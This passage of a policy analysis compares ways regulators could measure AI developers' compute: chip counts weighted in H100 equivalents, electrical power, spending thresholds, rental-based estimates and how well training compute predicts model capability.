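*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for inference that includes memory and links as well as arithmetic. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has about 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this index, a GB300 counts as eight H200s. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast and its memory bandwidth only 1.7 times as high, so most of the advantage must come from its larger memory, 4-bit arithmetic and links.

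The index models the hardware and leaves out software maturity. In a check with Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted. That does not necessarily halve the ratio of eight, since the H200 might also fall short of its predicted throughput.

### Sites

How well chips substitute for one another also depends on how a developer divides them among sites. Three sites with 100,000 H100e each can run inference about as well as one site with 300,000, because each request needs only a few chips and any site can handle it. The three sites can also run three sets of experiments as well as the single site can.

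A single large training run is harder to divide. After each step, the sites have to combine their updates to the model's weights. If the model has a trillion weights and the update to each takes two bytes, a site has to send about 16 trillion bits. That takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit a second, so if a step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips are idle for much of the time. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but the model may then learn less from each operation. For a single run, the three sites are worth between 100,000 and 300,000 H100e, depending on the connections and the training method. Sastry, Heim and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers usually concentrate AI clusters in large data centres for this reason.

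Single sites have become very large. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now has 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s working together, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. An inventory that lists chips by site would distinguish SpaceXAI from a developer with the same chips spread across ten sites.

### Software, failures and age

Chips never reach their peak rates for long in real work. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that its H100s achieved between 38 and 43 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate while training the largest model. The loss varies with the software and the skill of the engineers, so it affects comparisons between developers. In the latest round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train set models, better software alone raised AMD's results by about 20 per cent and Nvidia's by between 20 and 85 per cent, depending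 on the model. The upper end of that range exceeds many of the differences between chips that the weights are supposed to capture.

Much of this software works with only one maker's chips. SemiAnalysis says that the H100 has the deepest software support of any AI chip. To move training programs written for Nvidia's chips to TPUs or Trainium, a developer's engineers have to rewrite and retune the parts that control the hardware. This takes the most work for the first batch of unfamiliar chips and less for later ones, so the exchange rate improves with experience even though the chips' specifications stay the same.

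Many weak chips are a poor substitute for fewer strong ones because a larger cluster fails more often. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 H100s, and in one 54-day period it stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of those H100s would take about 110,000 H20s. If stoppages rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on that many H20s would stop about every half hour.

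An old chip keeps the same weight for as long as it stays in an inventory, although its value to the developer may fall. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so a developer that is short of electricity may switch off working H100s to make room for them. Unless the developer reports the change, the inventory will include both the old chips and the new ones.

### Replacement in practice

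DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed early on how much engineering can make up for a weaker chip. According to its technical report, it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was an earlier export version of the H100. It had the same peak arithmetic speed, but the links between chips were cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while they exchanged data, and did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than two months on that cluster. Counting an H800 as one H100 would have been roughly right for DeepSeek, but perhaps not for a developer with less skilled engineers.

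The largest American developers routinely replace one maker's chips with another's. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and Amazon has said that Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium2. A list limited to Nvidia's chips would therefore miss much of the computing power used by frontier developers. These cases do not show how many of one chip it takes to replace another, because neither Google nor Anthropic has published results from the same training run on two kinds of chip.

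The evidence on how well Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's is mixed. Epoch AI put the arithmetic performance of the Ascend 910B at about a third of an H100's. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend chips. But the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend for inference. China's Ascend sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2.

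MLPerf comes closest to a neutral comparison between makers, but its latest round allows few direct comparisons because the makers did not all run the same tests at the same scale. Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GB300s, Google's used 8,192 of its latest-generation TPUs and AMD's used only 128 chips. These entries are good evidence that TPUs can work together in their thousands, but AMD's chips remain untested at that scale. Hardwareluxx found only one clean three-way comparison, a test that adapted an existing model on eight chips of each type. It compared two types of AMD chip with Nvidia's older H200 and included no TPUs. Such a small test gives almost no evidence of how well the chips would work together in a large training run.

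The makers' own figures vary widely with the task. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, trains models up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300. For running agents, Nvidia's preliminary results show more than ten times the throughput per watt. One figure is per GPU and the other per watt, so they cannot be compared directly, but the gap is too large to come from the difference in units alone.

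### Four ways to count

Regulators could list chips by name, add them up with one set of weights, keep separate sums for training and inference, or measure electrical power. Each method produces a different comparison of the two developers with H100s and H20s.

| Measure | 100,000 H100s | 120,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| One sum, by 8-bit arithmetic | 100,000 | 18,000 |
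| One sum, arithmetic and bandwidth weighted equally | 100,000 | 81,000 |
| Separate sums: training | 100,000 | 18,000 |
| Separate sums: inference, by bandwidth | 100,000 | 143,000 |
| Rated power of the chips | 70 MW | 48 MW |

Counting chips by model name preserves all the information about chip types, and an inspector can check the count without deciding how one chip compares with another. But the count does not show which of two developers has more compute when they hold different chips. It also goes out of date quickly if the law lists the names. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 most of it, so a rule written for the H100 would have missed most of what Nvidia was selling.

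The same problem arises within a single product line. The number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled because the mix shifted towards faster chips. Developers are also designing chips that other companies may never buy, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, which is due in volume in 2027. A law could avoid listing chips by name if it required developers to report every chip above a set performance. Sastry and colleagues suggest four specifications to indicate the quality of each type: operations per second, the bandwidth of the links between chips, memory capacity and memory bandwidth.

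A single weighted sum is easy to publish and to compare with a threshold, and a new chip needs only a new weight. It is harder to choose which specifications go into the sum. If it combines arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the developer with H20s moves ahead once bandwidth makes up more than about 65 per cent of the weight. The right share depends on which work the regulator cares about, so engineers cannot settle it. A sum based on arithmetic alone has a clear meaning, as a rough measure of capacity for large training runs, but it undercounts chips like the H20 that are better at inference.

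An inventory could report separate totals for training and inference, which would match two of the senses of developer capability: the ability to build a better model and the scale at which a developer can run models. The training total could measure arithmetic capacity and count large sites separately, while the inference total could use an index like Li's. The choice of measure affects more than unusual export chips. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 per cent of the world's peak 8-bit compute but, on Li's index, about 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents.

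Both sums include the same chips, so a developer cannot use the whole of both at once, and reinforcement learning is hard to assign to either because it involves both training and inference. The inference weights also depend on an assumed task. If typical conversations became much shorter or a new technique shrank the cache, the weights would need revising even if the hardware stayed the same. Even so, separate sums are the best of the four methods for ranking developers with different mixes of chips, provided the regulator also keeps the underlying inventory and can recalculate the sums.

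Outsiders can estimate a building's electrical power without knowing which chips it contains. For fleets of similar age, power tracks arithmetic capacity fairly well across chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates about 945 H100e per megawatt for OpenAI's recent mix of Nvidia chips, 1,009 for Google's TPUs and 754 for Trainium2. Raising the assumed share of Trainium2 in Anthropic's fleet from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate of its compute by only 15 per cent.

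Power is a much worse measure over time and across tasks. Epoch AI found that OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. The gap can be far wider for inference. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Vera Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 systems. The average gain is probably much lower, since "up to" refers to the most favourable conditions, but even a small part of the 30-fold gain would make a fixed megawatt threshold outdated within one generation of chips.

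Accelerators can also rank differently by output per kilowatt than by output per chip. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, OpenAI reports that Jalapeño produces 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, while the GB300 produces 20 to 25 per cent more per chip. With the same number of chips, a developer could do more work using GB300s, but under a limit on megawatts it could do more using Jalapeños. A law that set such a limit would also have to specify where to measure the power, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips.

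## Aggregate spending as the alternative measure

Measuring spending does not require a conversion rate between different chips, because every accelerator, lease and salary already has a price in dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan base their sample clause on spending.

### The billion-dollar clause

The clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Work counts if its purpose is to develop or train models on large, varied datasets, with the foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least as well as a typical person. A bank with a $2 billion budget for fraud-detection software would fall outside the clause. Because planned spending counts, a regulator could act earlier than under a revenue test.

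Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording as an illustration and suggest several variants. A legislature could change the figure, or count only compute spending, leaving out staff and data. It could require a developer to exceed both a compute figure and a research figure, or only one of them. It could also add a model threshold, as New York did before it dropped its spending test.

Measuring spending has mostly practical advantages. Companies already keep accounts, and legislators without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a change in training methods. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets an agency with few experts concentrate on a few firms. Research spending also includes staff and data, which a chip count leaves out.

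Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect spending to change much more slowly than models do, but recent figures give this only weak support. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's reported bill for cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's bill rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, and it reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. Spending has grown more slowly than that, but still fast enough that a $1 billion threshold would fall from 15 per cent of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024 to 2 per cent in 2026.

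Ball and Ramakrishnan cite several American legal doctrines, besides the common-control tests of banking law, for dealing with developers that split their costs among subsidiaries. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company that its owners use as a front, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related firms. Labour law can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer.

These doctrines work well against sham subsidiaries. They are less useful when an independent partner pays, as Microsoft did before 2026 when it ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. They also do not settle how much of a parent company's research spending belongs to its AI division.

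### Which costs count

The word "spent" is ambiguous when a developer buys its own chips. Colossus 1 accounted for about $6 billion of capital spending in 2024, but accountants spread such a cost over the years they expect the equipment to last. Assuming that the equipment started running in September and will last six years, Epoch AI estimates that xAI charged only about $300 million of the cost to research that year. According to SpaceX's prospectus, its whole AI segment had research expenses of $1.176 billion in 2024, including research for the social network X. Without X's share, xAI's research expenses may have been under $1 billion, although it ended the year with about 203,000 H100e, almost as much as Anthropic had.

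A clause based on cash paid would have covered xAI easily. But it would count the full price of chips in the year of purchase and nothing afterwards, so a developer could drop out of the regime while still using all its chips. This problem doesn't arise when a developer rents chips, because it pays for them as it uses them.

Researchers and developers also disagree about which development costs belong in the total. The dispute began with training compute but applies equally to spending. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pre-training, the first large run, partly so that nobody has to measure again each time a developer fine-tunes the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, takes a similar position in its *Issue Brief*. It accepts training compute as a useful proxy until better ones are ready, but would count only end-to-end training and let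 developers exclude computations they had to repeat and branches of work they discarded.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that such exclusions create loopholes. Suppose, for example, that a developer spends $900 million training a large model that it never releases, then $20 million distilling it into a small one that it sells. If the rules count only the small model's training, the developer reports $20 million. Epoch AI notes that distillation, synthetic data and reward models (which score another model's answers during training) can use a lot of compute and improve capabilities, but regulatory frameworks often leave them out.

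Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count everything a project used except open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. The second exception could be hard to apply, since a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful. They would accept reasonable estimates but require itemised reports, and would set separate thresholds for cost and compute. Their count also leaves out labour and hardware purchases, so it is much narrower than the spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause.

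A company-wide annual total avoids much of this argument because it includes the cost of failed runs, discarded branches and unreleased models in the year the work happens, whichever product it was meant for. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. OpenAI had research and development expenses of $19 billion in 2025, of which about $8 billion was for compute. If final runs made up less than half of that compute, a rule that counted only final runs would have included under $4 billion, or at most about a fifth of research and development expenses.

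The difference between a developer's total spending and the cost of one training run could decide whether a law covers that developer. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 would cost between $4 million and $8 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range Epoch AI assumes for such work. That estimate is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to make the run possible. Even the cost of a single run can be hard for outsiders to estimate. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, Epoch AI puts the compute cost between $5 million and $51 million.

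### From purchases to a stock

To compare yearly spending with a compute stock, a regulator has to convert one into the other. National statisticians face the same problem when they estimate how many machines and buildings a country has, because they usually know what firms invest each year but not what they hold. Their standard solution is the perpetual inventory method. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statistical offices, describes how to add up past investment and correct it for retirement and loss of efficiency. For chips that run at full speed until their owner retires them, the calculation is:

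Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − Rₜ + Iₜ ÷ pₜ

Here Sₜ is the stock in H100e at the end of year t, Rₜ is the amount retired during the year, Iₜ is the money spent on chips, and pₜ is the price of one H100e.

Suppose a developer starts the year with 100,000 H100e, retires 10,000 and spends $7.2 billion on new hardware. Colossus 1 cost roughly $36,000, including buildings and networks, for each H100e that was running at the end of 2024. At that price, the developer adds 200,000 H100e and ends the year with 290,000. If the true price was $30,000, it ends with 330,000.

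Prices have to be adjusted for quality, or the higher price of a better chip will look like inflation. If a new accelerator costs twice as much as an H100 and does 2.53 times as many operations, the price of a chip has doubled but the price per H100e has fallen by about a fifth. The OECD manual recommends quality-adjusted prices for this reason. Dividing by H100e adjusts for arithmetic speed but not for memory or the links between chips.

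Statisticians also have to decide how to account for the age of equipment. The OECD manual distinguishes what old equipment can still produce from what it would sell for. In its example, a group of machines bought five years ago retains 45 per cent of its productive efficiency but only 27 per cent of its price. A regulator interested in capability should use the productive measure, since an accelerator's peak speed does not fall with its resale value. Company balance sheets are a poor guide here because they record what the chips originally cost, less depreciation to date.

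*Perpetual inventory method*, Dey-Chowdhury's guide to British practice, identifies the service life, the spread of retirement dates and the depreciation function as the key parameters. The OECD manual warns that the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on service lives, which are economic rather than physical. A firm may scrap a working machine because a better one has appeared, or keep an old one because it can't get a replacement. German statisticians assume that data-processing equipment lasts five years on average. But in 2026 Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it could not buy servers fast enough, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

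For fast-growing developers, errors in the price matter more than errors in service lives. In the example above, doubling the retirements to 20,000 lowers the final stock by 10,000, while the lower price raises it by 40,000. Service lives matter more in national economies because most investment there replaces old equipment. In the OECD manual's example, a year's investment of 1,176.5 currency units increases the stock by only 125. If AI developers' purchases level off, service lives will matter more for them too.

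The OECD notes that the full method requires relatively long investment records. This is a smaller obstacle for AI developers than for countries. xAI was founded in 2023, so its records would be short but complete. At an older company such as Google, chips bought many years ago make up very little of today's stock.

### From rent to a stock

Estimating a developer's stock of rented chips doesn't require a record of past purchases or retirements, because the developer stops paying when a lease ends. The stock, in H100e, is the current annual rate of spending on rentals divided by the cost of renting one H100e for a year.

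Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, for which no power figure was available. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A yearly total reflects the average size of the fleet over the year, so Epoch AI first estimated the rate of spending on 31 December 2024. Steady growth between the two years would put that rate at about $4 billion a year, but Epoch AI lowered its central estimate to $3.58 billion to allow for the chance that more of the growth came late in 2025.

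Epoch AI also had to estimate the price. Rents for an H100 on a one-year contract had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that because it had longer contracts and cheaper chips, though its bill may also have included services other than chips. Epoch AI used $1.95 per H100e-hour. At 8,760 hours a year, one H100e cost about $17,100 a year, so $3.58 billion would rent about 209,000 for a year.

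The 90 per cent interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, a factor of two. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about the rental price. The same money would rent about 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and about 163,000 at $2.50. Using the $2.5 billion total for 2024 without adjusting it to the end of the year would have given about 146,000, nearly a third too low.

### Spending and power compared

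OpenAI is the only leading developer for which Epoch AI has published estimates from both spending and electrical power for the same dates.

| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | From spending | 90% interval | From power | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million | 1.14–2.41 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |

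The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6 per cent, which is good evidence that spending can give the right order of magnitude when the price is roughly known. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32 per cent higher than the power estimate. The intervals overlap widely, so the estimates are consistent, but they give different rates of growth. OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 according to the spending model and 4.5-fold according to the power model. The company's cloud bill, unadjusted for prices or timing, grew only 2.4-fold.

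Epoch AI relies on the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year. The spending model requires converting annual totals into year-end rates and then guessing a price.

Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with its capacity. Its reported spending on compute in 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about 75 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI gives four possible explanations for the difference.

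Differences in efficiency explain only a little. Anthropic's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than OpenAI's newest Nvidia chips, so Anthropic's compute is smaller relative to OpenAI's when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) than in gigawatts. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had 68 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

Timing explains more. A chip that arrives in December counts fully in the year-end stock but adds only one month's cost to the year's bill, and Anthropic's compute seems to have grown faster than OpenAI's during 2025. If both grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of the year, Anthropic's average compute was about 63 per cent of OpenAI's. Timing could explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's average was about 375,000 H100e, less than a third of its year-end figure, which would require most of its new chips to have arrived late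 in the year.

A lower price could account for the rest. Assuming steady growth, the two companies' bills imply that OpenAI paid about $2.07 per H100e-hour and Anthropic about $1.38, a third less. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has similar arithmetic speed. Anthropic's price also includes its supplier's profit, so its discount is probably smaller than that.

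Fourth, the two sources may have measured different things. The spending figure comes from a press report, while the power figure is OpenAI's estimate of the capacity of Anthropic, a rival. If Anthropic had 1 gigawatt, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, its power capacity would have been 53 per cent of OpenAI's, and most of the discrepancy would disappear.

The hardware evidence indicates that Anthropic probably had more compute than its spending suggests. If the company had 42 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, it would have had about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses alone were supplying Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and the company also rented large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. A regulator who compared the two companies by spending would have ranked them correctly but would probably have greatly overestimated how far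 Anthropic was behind.

### What a dollar buys

The amount of compute that a fixed sum buys depends on the supplier, the contract and the date.

| Source of compute | Price per H100e-hour | H100e for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own TPUs, 2025 | Under $1.00 | More than 114,000 |
| Three-year rentals, August 2025 | $1.30–$1.60 | 71,000–88,000 |
| Anthropic's rentals, 2024 | $1.95 | 59,000 |
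| Google's rental from SpaceX, from October 2026 | About $4.50 | 25,000 |

The prices come from Epoch AI, except the last, which is calculated from Epoch's figures for the deal ($920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs) on the assumption that the chips are Blackwells, which together provide about 280,000 H100e. The payment may also cover more than the chips. Even so, a $1 billion spending threshold could correspond to more than four times as much compute for one developer as for another.

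The price of computing power has fallen steeply over the long run, but CNAS reports that by May 2026 renting an H100, a chip introduced in 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier. Demand had outgrown the supply of chips. A developer can exceed a spending threshold without adding hardware when rents rise, or add hardware and stay below the threshold when rents fall. An annual adjustment for general inflation would not correct this, because the threshold would have to follow the price of compute.

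The shortage also weakens the link between a developer's budget and what it can build next. Chipmakers have committed much of their future output under long contracts, so some extra capacity is unavailable at any price, according to CNAS. A developer that has just raised $10 billion may therefore be less able to train a large model next year than one that raised half as much two years ago and ordered early.

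Spending also diverges from compute when developers prepay or sign long contracts. A developer that pays in advance for a data centre reports the spending before the data centre provides any compute. The announced value of a contract is even less informative about current compute. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $2 billion, and no customer apart from its top two, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, contributed more than a tenth of it. Epoch AI concludes that Meta was then paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's average.

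In-house chips make spending even harder to compare. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports a category called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research but also includes philanthropy, legal costs and human resources. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development expenses. But Google gets more compute per dollar because it makes its own accelerators and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI calculates that if half the category went on compute, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for research alone, compared with about 900,000 for OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks that figure may be too high, since nobody outside Alphabet knows the true split.

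Pay and acquisitions can outweigh all other spending. More than half of OpenAI's research budget in 2025 went to things other than compute. The same year, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The deal was worth fifteen times the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause and included no accelerators. Whether it counted as research spending would depend on how the law treated acquisitions.

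### What spending adds

Such payments may still be evidence of capability. Skilled engineers helped DeepSeek train a strong model on chips with restricted links, and a hardware count would have missed their contribution. A research budget includes their salaries, though high pay may reflect competition between employers as much as skill. The budget also covers purchased data and fees for using other companies' models.

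Rents also reflect qualities that a count in H100e leaves out. In August 2025, an H200 rented for $1.60 an hour on a three-year contract and an H100 for $1.30. Both chips have the same weight in H100e, but customers paid 23 per cent more for the H200's larger and faster memory. The GB200 rented for $3.30, or 2.54 times as much as the H100, which is almost exactly its weight by arithmetic performance. The GB300 has nearly the same weight but rented for 3.05 times as much as the H100. In a market without severe shortages, rents may be a better guide to a chip's usefulness than any single specification.

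Annual spending also includes compute that a developer no longer has by the date of an inventory. Larkfield's accounts would include the rent for its 50,000 accelerators, which a year-end count would miss. A developer's bills also reflect what it uses regardless of which cloud company owns the chips or where they are, as long as the developer pays for them.

A regulator with access to both invoices and inventories could use each to check the other. For example, a developer that reported 200,000 H100e of rented compute and an annual bill of $500 million would be paying about $0.29 per H100e-hour, far below any price in the table. The regulator could then ask whether the developer had an unusual contract, had a partner that paid part of the cost, or had left something out of its accounts.

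## How well hardware predicts capability

Invoices and inventories can confirm that a developer has the hardware it reports, but not that the hardware makes it capable. That depends on three later steps, which a hardware count doesn't measure. The developer gives some share of its hardware to research, and its researchers divide that share between experiments and training runs. The methods they discover and the size of the runs then largely determine how good the model is. If one developer gets twice as much as another out of each step, its model could be as good as if it had eight times the hardware.

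### From chips to research

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, but other developers divide theirs differently. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year. A chart on Voronoi, a data graphics site, also includes Anthropic's inference spending and figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

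| Developer | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 78% |
| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | 95% |

The Chinese figures may cover less than a full year, but that would not affect the shares much. Developers with fewer customers can put a larger share of their hardware into research, so total stocks exaggerate the differences in research capacity. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 68 per cent as much compute as OpenAI, but about 82 per cent as much research compute if each developer used the same share of its chips for research as it did of its spending.

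Outsiders can be badly wrong about how much of a company's compute goes to one of its divisions. Epoch AI reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis that about 40 per cent of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. Google was probably running 3.4 million H100e, so DeepMind would have used nearly 1.4 million for training, over 50 per cent more than OpenAI used for research. That would leave only about 200,000 of DeepMind's estimated total for inference, which seems too little for a company that puts AI summaries in its search results. Epoch AI notes that the estimate is also hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half its AI compute serves its cloud business.

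### From research to training runs

Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and final training runs were a small part of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. A dollar spent on experiments also buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run because, as Epoch AI points out, chips stand idle between runs, when jobs fail and while engineers look for bugs.

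Good experiments can be far more valuable than the compute they use, because they show a developer how to train the next model. However, a large stock of hardware does not guarantee good results. Meta owned more than 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, including a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, less than 5 per cent of that stock, and Meta never released the model.

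Even the size of the final training run can be a poor guide to a model's quality. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, a score of 147.1 and estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later with about an eighth of that compute and a score of 150.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed in December with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and a score of 146.6. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the margins of error on the three scores overlap, but estimation error alone can't explain a hundredfold difference in compute.

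### What training compute explains

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of the difference in performance came from training compute, how much from methods that all developers share, and how much from a developer's own techniques, the "secret sauce" of the title. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. They estimated training compute at six operations per weight for each token of training data.

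Their regression has the form:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, c is its training compute and a is a constant. δ is the average effect of the release period, ν is the average effect of the developer, and ε is the variation left over for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, so gains can level off as scores approach 100 per cent. Mertens and his co-authors estimate b at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

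Dividing any other effect by b converts it into compute. The last period's effect, 0.69, is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7.5. A developer in late 2024 could therefore match a score from early 2023 with less than a seventh of the compute by using methods that had spread through the industry.

Developers also differed from one another. Microsoft's models performed as if it had trained them with 60 times as much compute as small developers used. The estimated factors are about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. The range across these five is about as wide as the range of their compute stocks in December 2025. But the data include few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the margins of error are too large to distinguish these three reliably from the small developers.

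Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for compute, developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. With that spread, if a developer trained two models in the same period with the same compute, one could score 35 per cent and the other 65 per cent.

Across all 809 models, training compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance. The developer and the period together explained about a fifth, and nearly half remained unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 per cent.

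The result for the frontier looks very different. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each one's performance among the terms of the regression. Training compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. The score rose from 30 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The table shows what each term contributed to the increase.

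| Source of the increase | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The components do not add up exactly because of rounding. The last one is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

The 32 per cent and the 80 to 90 per cent are compatible because they describe different things. The first concerns why models of all sizes differ from one another, including the small models that make up most of the 809, while the second concerns how the best model reached its score. The second figure matters more to a regulator trying to find the developers at the frontier, and the first to one worried about dangerous abilities in cheap models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per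 cent fell 50-fold over the period, and it fell about 8,000-fold once small developers were included.

The frontier result depends heavily on one outside estimate. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and his co-authors repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, and scaling still contributed most. However, they appear to have overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of about 18. Their figure, about 10^25.8 operations, is what their formula gives for all 671 billion of the model's weights, but the model uses only 37 billion for each token. On the smaller count, DeepSeek-V3 had only about four times the training compute of Llama 2 70B, and scaling would add about 0.5 to the log-odds, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. Re-estimating the whole regression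 would change both numbers, so this does not refute the finding, but it weakens the check that excluded outside estimates.

The slope is also uncertain at the top of the range. It was 0.47 for the larger half of the major developers' models. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about 70 per cent of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, much less than the main result suggests.

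Other limits affect how far the study applies today. Its data end in March 2025, and it relies mainly on one benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute played a similar role at the frontier (73 to 75 per cent), but the spread within developers was much wider, 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on their inference compute. When they were included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Many of the 809 models are also fine-tuned variants of shared base models. Variants of the same base model differ in score but hardly at all in training compute, which lowers the share of variation that compute can explain.

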